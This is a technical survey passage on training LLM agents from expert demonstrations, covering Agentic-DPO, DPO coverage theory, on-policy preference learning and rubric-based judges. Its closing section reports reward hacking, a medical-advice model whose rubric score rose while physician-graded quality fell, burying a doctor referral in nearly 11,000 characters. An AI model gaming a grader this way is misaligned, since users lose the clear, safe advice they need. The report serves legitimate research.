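*Agentic-DPO* (July 2026) requires the fewest resources of these constructions because it uses only expert trajectories, without running an environment or estimating a reward.

The method starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then, at states from the expert's trajectories, the current agent proposes four next actions. The method discards any that it cannot parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action. From the rest, it keeps the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability. This becomes the rejected action in the pair, and the expert's action is the preferred one. If no proposals remain, the method skips the state for that round. For example, if the expert selects "2 May" in a calendar, an agent that proposes "2 May" three times and "2 June" once produces a pair, while one that proposes "2 May" four times produces none. The method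 repeats this for five rounds, so the rejected actions continue to come from the current agent as it improves.

The training loss keeps a copying term next to the preference term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The method also rewrites each example in several formats and with different tool names. Otherwise the agent could learn to prefer a particular notation instead of the expert's decision. Some rewrites insert a failed tool call before the expert's action, so that the agent practises continuing after an error. This provides a little of the recovery training that expert records lack, but only for harmless errors. The inserted call returns an error message and changes nothing, whereas a click on June would change the whole booking.

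The table below shows the main results for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested. In the retail part of τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the agent makes several attempts at each task and learns from their scores.

| Training | τ-bench retail, tasks completed | Mind2Web, correct steps |
|---|---|---|
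| SFT | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| ETO | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 40.0% | not tested |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 41.4% | 64.4% |

On τ-bench, nearly all of the improvement came from the preference pairs, since varied formats added only two points. The result differs from that of online reinforcement learning by 1.4 points, which is well within the variation between runs. A training step of *Agentic-DPO* takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, and a step of GRPO takes 13.6 times as long. On StableToolBench, which tests choosing the right tool call, most of the improvement came from varied formats. They alone raised the 9B model from 78.5 to 92.2 percent, and the pairs added only about two points more.

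The doubling on τ-bench looks less impressive next to other work on the same benchmark. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached 35.9 percent on the retail tasks by only copying expert trajectories, with the older Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different expert trajectories and may have differed in their simulated customers. Still, the starting point of 21.7 percent seems low, and part of the gain may come from repairing a weak SFT run. The ETO figure also calls for caution, because its results at this model size had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs, and it beat SFT by more than ten points on the two smaller models.

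The Mind2Web score is a better measure of performance on unfamiliar material because it averages results on held-out tasks, websites and domains. The pairs raised this average 12 points above what varied formats achieved. *Agentic-DPO* reports only the average, so it is unclear how much of the gain holds in a new domain. Mind2Web also scores each action on a recorded page from the expert's path, so it cannot measure whether an agent recovers from its mistakes.

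Another test used tools from outside the training data. After training on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, the 9B model was tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls functions correctly. On the "Live" questions, it scored 56.1 percent before this training, 51.5 after SFT and 57.2 after *Agentic-DPO*. *Agentic-DPO* beat SFT by 5.7 points, mainly because SFT had lowered the model's score, and improved on the original model by about one point.

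The pairs also made better use of limited expert data. On StableToolBench, a 2B model trained with *Agentic-DPO* on a quarter of the trajectories performed as well as one trained on all of them using SFT with varied formats. Adding more rejected actions helped much less. Performance stopped improving once the agent proposed between two and four candidates per state, which suggests that one plausible mistake per state is enough.

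### Why similar pairs made another agent collapse

Zhang and colleagues tried a very similar recipe as a baseline for their own methods and got a much worse result. They paired each expert action with other actions in the same state and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO. The success rate rose from 47.3 percent with copying to 53.1 percent on WebShop, and from 80.5 to 82.8 percent on ALFWorld. Performance collapsed on both within a few dozen training steps, and these figures come from the best version saved before the collapse. They conclude that such preferences are a weaker training signal than the observed results of the agent's actions, which their own methods use.

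The two sets of pairs drew their alternatives to the expert's actions from different sources. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues picked eight at random from the list of permitted actions in each state. On WebShop, they combined as many as five random actions with suggestions from the original model, before it had learned from any expert. That model completed none of the WebShop tasks, so the trained agent had probably already stopped making many of the original model's errors.

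DPO's loss starts at the same value for every pair, even if the agent already gives the rejected action almost no probability, so training on these easy pairs is partly wasted on making an unlikely action even less likely. *Agentic-DPO* avoids much of this waste by using the agent's most probable wrong action as the rejected one and updating that choice as the agent changes.

The missing SFT term is another likely cause. Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline simply as DPO, which rewards only the gap between the probabilities of two actions. Both probabilities can fall while the loss improves, as long as the rejected action's probability falls faster, as Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thomson*, their account of a model family from the information company Thomson Reuters.

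Suppose the agent gives the expert's click on 2 May a probability of 0.5 and the rejected click on 2 June a probability of 0.2. Training lowers the first to 0.25 and the second to 0.002. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the agent is now half as likely to make the expert's click. The combined probability of actions outside the pair, such as clicking on July or typing something unreadable, has grown from 0.3 to 0.75. With an SFT term weighted at 0.5, the fall in the probability of the expert's click would add 0.35 to the loss. This is more than the 0.18 drop in the DPO loss, so the combined loss would rise and training would move away from this outcome.

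An experiment in *Agentic-DPO* supports this explanation up to a point. On StableToolBench, the full method brought a 2B model to 90.9 percent. Without the SFT term during preference training, the model reached 72.5 percent, 11 points below SFT with varied formats and no pairs. So the same pairs helped with the SFT term and hurt without it. But the agent trained without the term did not break down completely, so the term is unlikely to be the whole reason for the collapse on WebShop. At the start of preference training, the SFT term pulls on the model much more strongly than the pairs do.

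Training settings also matter. Song and colleagues tried single-action pairs on WebShop, judging each action by the final score of the attempt that followed. With the settings that had worked for whole trajectories, the average score fell from 63.1 to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy raised it to 62.8, still no better than SFT. They suspect that the final score was too inaccurate a measure of a single action. *Agentic-DPO* avoids this source of noise by treating the expert's action as the better one.

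No experiment has changed these factors one at a time on the same task. The most informative test would be to rerun the baseline of Zhang and colleagues using the mistakes the agent is currently most likely to make as the rejected actions, first without an SFT term and then with one. For now, the evidence suggests that single-action pairs can work well but are easy to get wrong. They seem to need plausible mistakes and something that keeps the agent likely to choose the expert's action.

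### Pairs as preparation for reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues used preference pairs as an intermediate stage of training, to prepare the Thomson models for reinforcement learning. They regard reinforcement learning as the most direct way to turn knowledge into useful behaviour, but a resource-intensive one. An agent can discover by trial and error that answers should follow a certain format, for example, but showing it pairs in which only one answer follows the format takes fewer resources.

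Their preference training has two stages. The first uses a broad mixture of tasks, and the second specialises in agentic work, using synthetic research tasks with records of up to 64,000 tokens. Like *Agentic-DPO*, they keep an SFT term and correct for length. In the first stage, they give the SFT term a large weight where there is one correct answer or a strict format, and a small or zero weight where the pair reflects a preference about style, since many other answers would be just as good. In the agentic stage, they use one modest weight throughout.

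More surprisingly, they left out the separate SFT stage that normally comes first. In their trials, simple SFT quickly damaged the model's general abilities, even with general examples mixed in, while DPO damaged them much less. In *Agentic-DPO*, however, accuracy on StableToolBench dropped to zero without initial SFT, because the agent's actions drifted out of the required format and the test could not parse any of them.

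The models' starting points probably explain the difference. The larger Thomson model began as Qwen3.5-397B, which already followed instructions and used tools, and its earlier training on documents had included some instruction-style examples. The zero result came from models with two and four billion parameters that had to learn a specific action format. A capable model may be able to learn from comparisons without first copying the demonstrations that a small model needs.

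## Why preference pairs inherit the gaps in their source

A preference pair teaches an agent which mistake to avoid as well as what the expert did. But pairs built from an expert's records cover the same states as the records. *Agentic-DPO* includes a short proof that, at the start of training, these pairs also push the model in the same direction as copying the expert.

### The first step of training

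Take one state from an expert's trajectory and a fixed list of possible actions. The model gives each action $a$ a score $z(a)$, called a logit, and the action's probability is $e^{z(a)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. That sum cancels when the DPO loss compares two actions, so the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \big[z(a^+)-z(a^-)\big]-\big[z_{\text{ref}}(a^+)-z_{\text{ref}}(a^-)\big]$$

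When training begins, the model is identical to the reference policy, so $m=0$ and the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\beta/2$. Raising the preferred action's logit increases $m$, and raising the rejected action's logit decreases it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is therefore $-\beta/2$ for the preferred action, $+\beta/2$ for the rejected one and zero for all others.

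Now average over many pairs. Suppose the expert chooses actions with probabilities $q$ and the rejected actions are random samples from the reference policy. Then

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

Training moves the logits against the gradient, so both losses raise the logits of actions that the expert takes more often than the reference policy does, and lower the rest. DPO's first step is the same as an SFT step with the learning rate multiplied by $\beta/2$.

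Suppose the reference policy at the calendar assigns probability 0.5 to the expert's click on 2 May, 0.2 to a click on 2 June and 0.3 to all other actions, treated as one. The SFT gradient is then (−0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the DPO gradient with $\beta = 0.1$ is one twentieth of that.

The match is exact only at the start of training and only if the rejected actions are plain samples from the reference policy. *Agentic-DPO* instead uses the agent's most probable mistake. If that is always 2 June, the gradient becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}(-1, 1, 0)$, so the whole downward push falls on 2 June, which is the contrast that pairs add. The direction now differs from that of SFT, but the paper proves that a small enough step still brings the policy closer to an expert who always takes the same action.

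The preference term is also small in these formulas. *Agentic-DPO* sets $\beta$ to 0.008 and gives the SFT term a weight of 0.5. In this simplified picture, more than 99 percent of the first step is copying, which makes the method's gains over SFT harder to explain. The choice of states may explain part of the gains. The method skips states where the agent already agrees with the expert, so the copying term also concentrates on states where the agent still makes mistakes. None of the reported ablations copies the expert at those selected states without using the pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from contrast.

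Either way, every state in the training data comes from the expert's trajectories. Training on a pair at step 3 makes the agent less likely to click 2 June, but no pair shows what to do once June is selected. *Agentic-DPO* acknowledges this limit and recommends the method for cases where the expert's trajectories already cover the important decisions.

Whole-trajectory pairs, such as those in ETO, include states after the mistake, but only on the rejected side. Training on them lowers the probability of clicking 5 June, but they don't show a better action, so the data does not determine which other actions become more likely.

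### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind ETO) shows how much this matters. It treats a complete response as one action and examines how well the reference policy covers the actions that a trained policy might take.

Global coverage requires a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

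$$\max_{s,a}\; \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

The possible policies include one that always gives the rarest response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model gives every string of text some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but it is often too large to be useful. If a response has 20 tokens and the model gives each a one-in-ten chance, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{20}$.

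Local coverage makes the same demand only of policies near the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

averaged over states. It is infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. For policies within a given distance, the largest ratio is $C_{\text{loc}}$, which is never greater than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

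Song and colleagues then compare DPO on fixed pairs with the older two-stage method, in which a reward model learns from the same pairs and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own samples. They score a policy by its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. The trained policy then falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

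| Method | Shortfall | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Global |
| Reward model and online reinforcement learning | $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Local |

Without global coverage, a small $\varepsilon$ gives no guarantee at all for DPO.

The online method needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples and uses a reward model with bounded outputs. If those outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$. This limit still allows large changes. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigned a probability of one in 485 million.

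### A bad policy with a perfect score

A small example shows how DPO can fail. It adapts a counterexample by Song and colleagues to the flight booking. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the judge prefers opening the sorting menu to choosing the top flight 75 percent of the time.

| Action | Reference policy | Best policy | Leaky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sorting menu | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.679 |
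| Choose the top flight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| Log out | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

The best policy keeps some probability on the worse action because of the penalty for deviating from the reference policy. The leaky policy multiplies both action probabilities by about 0.905 and assigns the remaining probability to logging out.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions that appear in pairs. That ratio is 3 for both policies, so both have an expected loss of 0.562, the lowest possible. A policy of (0.075, 0.025, 0.9), which logs out nine times in ten, has the same loss. Adding any number of pairs that compare the same two actions would not distinguish these policies.

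Online reinforcement learning does separate the leaky policy from the best one. The leaky policy logs out in about one sample in ten, and each time the KL penalty is infinite because the reference policy never logs out. Real language models do not assign probabilities of exactly zero, but the difference would still be easy to detect by sampling. If the reference policy logs out one time in a million, the leaky policy's divergence is about 1.1, compared with 0.13 for the best policy, while the DPO loss remains the same. An SFT term on the sorting menu would also help.

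But DPO training might never reach the leaky policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises this objection, and the gradient derived earlier supports it. If each action has its own logit, training on a pair raises one logit, lowers another by the same amount and leaves the third, for logging out, unchanged. When the two compared actions start with equal probabilities, this makes logging out slightly less likely.

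Training can still temporarily shift probability to actions outside the preference pair. Suppose the agent opens the menu (the right action) 10 percent of the time, chooses the top flight (the common mistake) 80 percent of the time and logs out 10 percent of the time. Raising the first logit by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes these probabilities to about 41, 44 and 15 percent. Logging out becomes more likely because the mistake loses more probability than the right action gains. With further training, logging out becomes less likely again. Agents that train on their own most probable mistakes often start with probabilities like these, which is another reason to keep an SFT term.

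Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 unrelated responses. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from half of the responses, and the average probability of the other half rose even though the data contained no information about whether those responses were good.

### Preferences that carry over to unseen actions

The main reply to the counterexample is that a language model's actions are related. The same parameters produce all of them, so training on one calendar changes what the agent does on others. This is presumably how *Agentic-DPO* could improve results on websites held out of training.

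Song and colleagues give an example in which this works perfectly. Each response has two features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them.

| Response | Features | True reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The true reward weights the features 1 and 10, respectively. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion holds only in this order.) The pairs compare responses 1 and 2 and never include response 3. With enough pairs, the model learns that moving from the first feature towards the second is an improvement. Going from response 2 to response 3 repeats that change, so response 3 must be better still. The final column shows the policy with $\beta = 1$.

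Both responses in the data become less likely, including the preferred one. This is the right outcome here because the best response is absent from the data, whereas in the agent experiments a falling probability for the expert's action was a warning sign. Song and colleagues repeated the test with 100 responses described by 16 features, using pairs from only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50.

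Under these conditions, the pairs must differ in every feature that matters, but they don't need to include every response. A travel agent's records might compare $900 and $700 fares but include no $500 fare. An AI agent that has learned from them to prefer cheaper flights will still choose correctly when a $500 fare appears.

The same lesson fails if the 500-dollar fare is for the wrong day and all the fares in the records were for the right one. The pairs varied in price but not in date, so the agent could not learn from them how to weigh price against date. Extrapolation is also unreliable when the expert's preference follows a feature only up to a point, for instance if the expert prefers cheaper flights until one requires a night in an airport.

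Even complete coverage is not enough if the model cannot represent the expert's preferences. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and it starts with all three equally likely. Nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third.

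The first response is better than the third, so DPO raises $\theta$. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three. If $\beta = 1$ and every pair compares the first and third responses, training ends at $\theta = 1$, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, even though every label followed the true rewards and the reference policy covered every response.

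This is consistent with the guarantee for global coverage, which assumes that the policy fits the true rewards well on the responses it has seen, something a one-parameter policy cannot do. Language models have billions of parameters, so such a crude conflict is unlikely, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses is vastly larger. When the fit is imperfect, the result depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. In pairs built from an expert's records, that frequency depends on the situations the expert happened to meet and the mistakes the agent happened to make. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to account for what the policy cannot represent, and it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

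A separate reward model may extrapolate better than the policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the reward implied by a language model's own probabilities, which is what DPO trains, with the reward from a small output layer added to the model. Even with the same data, loss and underlying model, the implied reward tends to generalise worse, particularly on unfamiliar data, because it relies more on superficial features of the tokens. An agent trained with DPO might learn to favour the text "2 May" rather than whichever date the user asked for. Rewriting examples with different formats and tool names, as *Agentic-DPO* does, should weaken some of these cues but not all.

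### Adding samples without adding labels

Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) to fix a weakness in DPO, which can shift probability to responses unlike those in its data. HyPO applies the usual DPO loss to the recorded pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, which don't need preference labels, and uses them to compute a KL penalty that discourages this shift.

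On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the method improved both quality and closeness to the reference policy.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These models are small and old. HyPO also still did worse than full online reinforcement learning on the same task. Song and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model may generalise better, which fits the later comparison of reward models.

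The general chat experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length, HyPO won 30.7 percent of comparisons and DPO won 28.4 percent. HyPO also had a length penalty in these runs, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

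HyPO limits the damage from gaps in the data but doesn't fill them. Its new samples show where the policy has drifted, but no one judges whether the drift was an improvement. If the agent discovers a price filter that works better than the expert's sorting menu, the penalty still pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour.

### How fresh comparisons improve their own coverage

In on-policy DPO, the current policy generates new pairs, a judge labels them so that the policy can train on them, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can need far fewer labels than training on a fixed dataset.

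The analysis assumes that logits are a weighted sum of known features, as in the linear example. The coverage number $C$ compares how much those features vary under the best policy with how much they vary under the policy that generates the pairs. If the best policy's responses vary in some respect in which the sampled responses hardly ever vary, the pairs contain little information about it, and $C$ is large. $C$ falls towards 1 as the policy that generates the pairs approaches the best one.

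Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's weights and the best weights after $k$ rounds. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, one more round of $n$ labelled pairs gives

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $c$ collects the constants. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and the next distance smaller again.

Kim and colleagues prove that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. To illustrate how strong the effect can be, we can assume the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 5 and a batch size for which $\sqrt{c/n} = 0.02$.

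| Labelled batches | On-policy DPO | All pairs from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.48 |

The method in the last column improves only with the square root of the amount of data, because its coverage stays as poor as at the start. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for every method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs, so in the worst case, changing the loss function would not remove the problem.

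Reducing the distance from an initial upper limit of $R$ to $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs with fixed data. On-policy DPO requires the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. If $R = 5$, $C = e^{10}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2.2 million pairs with fixed data and 86,000 with on-policy DPO, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

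Both methods still depend on the first batch, which comes from the starting policy. If that batch were a quarter of the size in the example, 0.02 would double to 0.04, and the limit after one round would be 5.9, worse than where it began. Below a size roughly proportional to the starting value of $C$, the theory does not guarantee progress. If an agent never opens the sorting menu in a thousand attempts, no pair will show that opening it is better. Expert demonstrations are therefore useful even when most of the training happens later, because they make good actions common enough to appear in the first batch. This may also partly explain why ETO's pairs made an untrained agent worse on WebShop but helped once the agent had copied some successes.

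In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt and a reward model labelled them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.4% |

The direction of the result agrees with the theory and with the larger gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found. But the on-policy run received new labels in every round, while the other run reused its old ones. The on-policy run's advantage therefore comes from both better coverage and more labels.

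Kim and colleagues also designed a sampler that avoids the dependence on starting coverage. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses, chosen before training so that the comparisons vary in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed depends on the number of features rather than on $C$. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also reaches a guarantee without offline coverage, by adding an exploration bonus to a DPO-style objective.

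Such designs show that poor starting coverage can sometimes be overcome. They are harder to apply to a browser agent because nobody has listed the relevant features. Deliberately varying the agent's actions on a live website can also cost money, for instance when it tries the "Pay now" button.

### Spending new labels where old data is thin

Developers who already have expert data would like to label only what that data lacks. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyses HPO, a method that does roughly this. Unlike the similarly named HyPO, HPO collects labels for its new samples. In each round it trains on a mixture of recorded and new pairs, with an added term that encourages trajectories unlike those it has already sampled.

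Their main comparison again uses a linear model, this time with $d$ features and $T$ new comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case shortfall for a purely online method is at least $\sqrt{d^2/T}$, and the corresponding limit for purely offline learning has the same form. HPO's shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of independent directions among the features that the recorded data covers poorly. If there are 100 directions and the records cover 90 of them well, HPO reaches a given accuracy with about a tenth of the new comparisons. If they cover none, it gains nothing. The omitted constants include one that grows exponentially with the size of the reward, so a tenth is a guide to the scaling and not a forecast.

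The records do not have to contain the best policy's actions, because poor trajectories are also useful if they differ in informative ways. A clumsy booking that involves trying three filters and going back twice may cover more than another flawless booking, provided that someone has compared it with an alternative.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features. Offline methods learned poor policies from the 500 recorded pairs. HPO started from those same pairs and did better than both purely offline and purely online methods that used the same total number of pairs. The proof covers tasks with many steps, but the experiment used a task with only one step.

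### What these models leave out

Song et al. and Kim et al. both treat a complete response as a single action. This is reasonable for a chat reply, where only the text changes between tokens. But an agent's environment responds after every action, and coverage can worsen each time. If the starting policy gives the right action a probability of one half at every step, the ratio that defines coverage is 2 for a single step but $2^{30}$, or about a billion, for a 30-step trajectory.

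This may overstate the difficulty, since many different trajectories can succeed and mistakes can often be undone. Still, the data may seem to cover a policy well when each action is considered separately, yet cover its full trajectories very poorly.

Bose and colleagues model separate steps and compare whole trajectories. However, the formula that lets a DPO-style loss replace the reward applies to settings where an action fully determines the next state. This is true of text generation but not of a booking site, where a fare can sell out between clicks.

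Expert pairs also break an assumption about the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, the worse action sometimes wins, and how often it wins limits how far DPO separates the two actions' probabilities. In expert pairs, the expert's action is always labeled the winner. Training can therefore always lower the loss by making the rejected action less likely, so the loss has no finite optimum. In practice, the SFT term and the decision to stop training limit this separation. Song et al. and Kim et al. also assume that both actions in a pair come from the same sampling policy, but here one comes from the expert and the other from the agent.

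On-policy methods need a judge to label every new pair, and Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that these labels follow the true preferences. If the judge is flawed, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The original expert could be the judge but would have to examine thousands of attempts, many of them tedious.

Finally, the guarantees apply to new samples from the same mix of tasks as the training data. For an agent trained on flight bookings, they describe how well it will choose among actions on similar bookings. Its performance on a visa form depends on what the two tasks share, which none of these theorems measures.

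## Human rules, written principles and learned judges

A demonstration records what an expert did in the situations the expert encountered, so it cannot be used to grade an agent's work on a visa form that no expert filled in. Rules, checklists and trained judges can be used to grade any behaviour, including behaviour that no expert demonstrated. They let the agent practise in situations far beyond the expert's records, but the grades have to be correct in those situations too.

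People can judge attempts themselves, as AMOR's reviewers do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they are too slow to grade every one. Developers therefore look for ways to write down human judgement once and reuse it.

### Fixed rules

The simplest judge is a short program. A format check rejects any action the environment cannot parse, and a list of forbidden actions might stop an agent from paying before the user confirms. *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, subtracts credit for malformed or inadmissible actions. Several of the fine-tuning methods Du and colleagues tabulate use rules or human checks to decide which trajectories to keep. A scripted policy, such as the search program that supplied the ScienceWorld demonstrations, goes further and chooses the right action itself.

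Researchers can also use rules to create bad examples with specific faults. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for judges of agent behaviour, in which rules created some of the faulty trajectories. One rule drops a constraint that the user set, and another repeats a failed tool call unchanged. These trajectories hardly need a judge, because their faults were introduced deliberately.

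Rules take almost no computation to apply and give the same answer every time, but their author has to describe good behaviour in advance. Suppose a user wants one ticket, leaving on 2 May and returning on 5 May, and a developer wants to stop the agent from booking June instead. The developer writes a rule that rejects any booking whose summary shows a date other than the two the user asked for.

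| Booking | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime flights on 2 May and 5 May | Accept | Accept |
| Daytime flights on 2 June and 5 June | Reject | Reject |
| Leaves late on 2 May and lands on 3 May, returns on 5 May | Reject | Accept |
| Daytime flights on 2 May and 5 May, for two passengers | Accept | Reject |

The developer foresaw the first two cases. In the third, if the overnight flight is the cheapest, the rule marks it as rejected in a preference pair and a more expensive daytime flight as preferred, so the agent learns to overpay. Checking only departure dates would fix this case, but the new rule would still give the wrong result when a user adds that 3 May is also fine.

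### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a task, which a language model acting as judge checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the agent's work, $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria, $w_k$ is that criterion's weight and $s$ is the judge's score on it. A judge with the criterion "the dates suit the user's request" can accept the overnight flight, because it can interpret the words.

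In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an agent without checking whether it had completed its tasks. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps. The agent made six attempts at each task. GPT-5.4 wrote criteria from the instruction, added more after reading each attempt, and merged the lists. It then graded every attempt, and the method dropped any criterion that no attempt had failed. Each attempt scored $(p-f)/(p+f)$, where $p$ and $f$ are the numbers of applicable criteria it passed and failed.

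The judge also cites the steps behind each verdict, which helps identify which steps were at fault. Suppose the June booking scored below its group's average, so that ordinary training would push against each of its eight steps with a strength of 1. For simplicity, assume the steps are equally long. The judge passes the criteria on cities and sorting, citing steps 1, 2, 6 and 7, and fails the one on dates, citing step 3.

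In a below-average attempt, a step's weight is the fraction of the criteria citing it that the attempt failed. Step 3 gets 1 and the four good steps get 0. The three uncited steps each get the average of those five weights, 0.2. Dividing the total push of 8 in proportion to these weights gives 5 to step 3, 1 to each uncited step and 0 to the good steps. ETO cannot spare steps 6 and 7 in this way.

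| Training | AppWorld, normal test | AppWorld, tasks with unseen apps | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Reward from AppWorld's own tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| One fixed rubric for all tasks, no step credit | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| *DRACO* | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Rubrics did at least as well as the environment's own tests, even though the agent never learned whether it had succeeded. Most of the improvement came from the fixed rubric, which accounts for 11.7 of the 15.9 points gained on the normal test and 10.8 of the 11.8 gained with unseen apps. Tailoring criteria to each attempt therefore helped mostly with familiar apps. The banking tasks test transfer, since all the training took place in AppWorld, but there are only 97 of them, and *DRACO*'s lead over the outcome reward is fewer than three tasks.

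Rubrics can also help to choose among finished attempts. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a software project and then wrote criteria for a fix, and GPT-5 graded 16 candidate fixes against those criteria. With candidates from one coding model, choosing the top-scoring fix solved 54.2 percent of 500 real software issues. Choosing at random solved 39.6 percent, and always choosing a correct fix when one existed would have solved 65.6 percent.

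Some fixes passed the project's tests but scored badly on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54 percent of the failed criteria in these cases as useful, for example because they caught an edge case that the tests had missed. It classified the other 46 percent as not useful, including some that required one particular solution when others would have worked.

### Satisfying the rubric and failing the user

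A weighted sum lets an agent make up for a serious omission with trivial extras. If ten criteria have equal weight, a reply that misses the one that matters loses a tenth of the reward, but it can earn that back by meeting one more easy criterion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on rubrics for medical advice raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

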